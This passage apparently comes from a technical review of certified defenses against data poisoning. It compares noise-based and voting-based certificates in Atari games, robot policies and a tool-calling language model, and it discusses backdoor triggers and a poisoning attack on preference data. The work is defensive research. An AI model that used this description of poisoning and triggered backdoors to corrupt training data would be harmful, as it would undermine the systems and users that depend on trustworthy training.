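In Freeway, the right move is nearly always to go forward, so votes from earlier steps are still relevant. In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes quickly, and voting over time lowered both the reward and the tolerance. The Breakout reward for a single policy varied widely between runs, so it is uncertain exactly how much voting lowered the reward there.

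The Freeway log has 121,892 trajectories and the Breakout log has 209,049. With ordinary voting, the average tolerance is therefore about 0.014% of the Freeway log and 0.001% of the Breakout log, and even the most stable states tolerated only about 0.02% and 0.01%. These shares are low partly because the logs are large. With 50 groups, the ceiling of 25 changes is 0.02% of the Freeway log but would be 2.5% of a log of 1,000 trajectories.

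### Noise in place of separate groups

Liu, Cullen and colleagues obtain certificates from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model reveals about any one person's data. At each training step, their algorithm draws a random sample of records, limits how much each record can contribute to the update, and adds random noise. For guarantees about trajectories, it limits each whole trajectory's contribution instead.

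A changed record can then shift an update only slightly, and the noise partly hides the shift. If logs A and B differ by r changes, the following holds for every set S of possible policies:

P(policy from A is in S) ≤ e^ω · P(policy from B is in S) + δ

Here ω is the privacy loss, which measures how much the distribution of learned policies can change, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. The privacy loss grows with r. Privacy papers usually write it as ε, but it is not a contamination level.

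If the total reward lies between 0 and b, this inequality gives a floor on the expected reward:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^−ω · (J(clean) − bδ)

Suppose the robot delivers 90% of parcels after training on the clean log, and δ is 0.001. If r changes give a privacy loss ω of 0.1, the robot still delivers at least 81% on average. If ω is 0.7, the guaranteed minimum falls to 45%. When δ is zero, each change adds the same amount to ω. If that amount is 0.01, the guaranteed minimum falls to half the clean reward after about 69 changes.

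This calculation doesn't require a search over runs, so it also works for continuous actions and for environments with random outcomes. But the floor applies to the average over the random noise in training, so a single policy can fall below it.

To certify single actions, Liu, Cullen and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and count their votes. The vote shares are estimates of how likely the noisy training is to produce a policy that prefers each action. If these probabilities are 80% and 20% for two actions and δ is zero, the first action remains the more likely one as long as

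0.8e^−ω > 0.2e^ω

which means that ω must be below 0.69. Fifty policies give only a rough estimate of the probabilities. With three possible actions and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that the leading action has a probability of at least about 85%.

### What the noise buys and costs

Liu, Cullen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own logs of 2 million records per game. The table shows the results for DQN, which earned 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout without any defense.

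| Log | Defense | Reward without poisoning | Average tolerance in trajectories | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 976 trajectories | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 3.3% |
| | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 6.0% |
| | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 10.5% |
| | COPA, 50 groups | 16.4 | 10.1 | 1.0% |
| Breakout, 3,648 trajectories | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 0.09% |
| | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 0.21% |
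| | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 0.46% |
| | COPA, 50 groups | 325.7 | 6.6 | 0.18% |

In Freeway, the noise-based defense tolerated almost six times as many changed trajectories as COPA at similar clean rewards, which were about 17% below those from training without a defense. In Breakout, it tolerated only 15% more. The figure of about five times larger certificates in the paper's summary is for the most stable states, not the average.

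COPA's average tolerance in Freeway was 16.8 trajectories in the original tests and 10.1 here. The tolerated share of the log rose from 0.014% to 1.0% because the log used here has less than a hundredth as many trajectories.

The same difference in log size exaggerates another comparison. Liu, Cullen and colleagues report that they can guarantee at least half the clean reward in Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. The percentages differ about 900-fold, but the number of poisoned trajectories differs only about sevenfold, since 7.17% of 976 trajectories is 70 and 0.008% of COPA's original log is about 10. In Breakout, the counts are about 75 and 16. COPA's guarantee also applies to one short, repeatable run, while the newer one applies to the average reward in full games.

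Certificates for single records cover a much smaller share of the log. At noise level 2 in Freeway, the average tolerance was 145.5 records, or 0.007%. At noise level 1.5 in Breakout, it was 7.9 records, or 0.0004%. The Breakout figure is barely higher than the 7.6 whole trajectories in the table, and a guarantee for 7 trajectories already covers any 7 records.

The tolerance depends heavily on how one calculates the privacy loss that builds up over training. The results above use Rényi differential privacy, which tracks this loss more tightly than the δ version in the formulas. With the δ version, the average tolerance in Freeway at noise level 2 was 0.7 trajectories, compared with 58.7 under the Rényi version.

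The reward floors also probably hold with less than the stated 99.9% confidence. To estimate the clean reward, Liu, Cullen and colleagues ran each of the 50 policies ten times and applied an inequality as if all 500 runs were independent, but runs of the same policy aren't independent.

### Certificates and attacks on the same task

A certificate and an attack are comparable only if they use the same task, training method and unit for measuring corrupted data. Kalra and colleagues, for instance, report backdoor success rates for a car-racing task and measure poisoning as a share of records, so their results don't test a certificate that counts poisoned trajectories in Freeway.

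Liu, Cullen and colleagues provide one matching comparison, for HalfCheetah. An ordinary policy earned 96.5, and training at noise level 2 lowered this to 87.0. They then replaced all the rewards in some of the log's 2,000 trajectories with either random values or the true rewards in reverse.

| Poisoned trajectories | Certified floor | Average reward, random rewards | Average reward, reversed rewards |
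|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

With 10% of trajectories poisoned, the worst achievable average is therefore between 48.8 and 68.5. These attacks don't choose which trajectories to alter, and they leave the states and actions unchanged. A stronger attack could bring the average closer to the floor, so the gap doesn't show that the certificate is too conservative.

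### Certificates for cloned policies

Recent work has also produced certificates for imitation learning. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 logged examples of calls to software tools, divided into 500 groups of 100. Their certificate gives the number of changed examples needed to make the vote select a different valid tool call, rather than the number needed to change the output at all. The median was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the log, which is nearly the maximum for 500 groups.

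The combined model chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% before fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although running them in parallel would remove the delay. All the models started from the same pretrained network, so the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

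Long outputs are harder to certify, because a change to one token affects all the later ones. A guarantee for a whole answer is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 groups on human preference data. For one of the models, an average of 6.1 tokens at the start of each answer were certain to stay the same with one changed example, and the average fell to half a token with nine.

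In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) certify a single network instead of a vote. Their method tracks a range of possible values for each parameter during training. At each update, it calculates the smallest and largest changes that a given number of poisoned records could cause, and widens the ranges to include them. The final ranges contain every network that the poisoned training could produce. They have applied the method to a network that learns to steer from driving logs, with a limit on how far each false label can deviate from the true one.

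The ranges tend to be too wide. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method picks the most harmful records separately for each parameter, although a real adversary must use the same records for all of them. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), the resulting guarantees can become useless within a few training steps.

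Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve voting certificates instead. In the usual calculation, one false label is enough to change a group's vote, but many groups could withstand several. If every group in the 34-to-12 vote needed at least three false labels to change, an adversary would need at least 33 false labels rather than 11. On a standard set of small photographs, their method with 10 groups certified predictions against up to 26.5% more false labels in the median than ordinary voting with 1,000 groups.

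A cloned policy with discrete actions is also a classifier, so the same calculation could in principle protect it against false actions. But the calculation doesn't cover false states, and its exact version applies only to extremely wide networks.

### Stable but wrong

Most of these certificates guarantee that poisoning cannot change an action, whether the action is good or bad. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if poisoning cannot change it, and "certified correct" if it is also right.

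More noise makes a policy depend less on the log, which can make it more stable but also make it perform worse. In Breakout, raising the noise level from 1 to 2 for C51, another value learner, increased its average tolerance from 3.9 to 21.7 trajectories but reduced its clean reward from 369 to 103.

### Triggers at deployment

Voting can offer some protection against triggers. If an adversary adds five demonstrations with a yellow sticker, they can change at most five of the robot's 50 votes, whether or not a sticker is in view. If the other 45 policies vote to go straight when there is a sticker on a gate, the robot goes straight.

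Certifying this, however, requires computing the votes for an image that contains the sticker, which is possible only if the trigger is known. The reward search of Wu and colleagues covers only runs in a clean environment, so its lower bound on reward doesn't apply once the adversary has put up a sticker. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The framework of Sosnin, Müller and colleagues does cover adversaries who alter the input at deployment, as long as the user specifies which alterations are possible.

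Splitting the data may help even where no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack that altered 10% of a preference dataset, enough to put poisoned examples in essentially every group. In the setting where the attack worked best, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

### Errors that share a cause

A certificate for ten trajectories holds whichever ten are corrupted, but bad trajectories often share a cause. Suppose one operator's camera was faulty throughout 200 runs. COPA's formula would scatter these runs over about 49 of the 50 groups, and the certificate would no longer guarantee anything, even though only one operator was affected.

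Assigning trajectories by operator would put all 200 runs in one group, so they could change only one vote. The certificate would then cover a number of corrupted operators instead of trajectories, but each policy would learn from only a few people's driving. Noisy training could avoid that drawback by limiting each operator's total contribution to an update. The algorithm that Liu, Cullen and colleagues use for trajectories began as a way to limit the influence of each user's data, so adapting it to operators would be a small change. The certified number of operators might still be low, since each one would supply a large share of the log.
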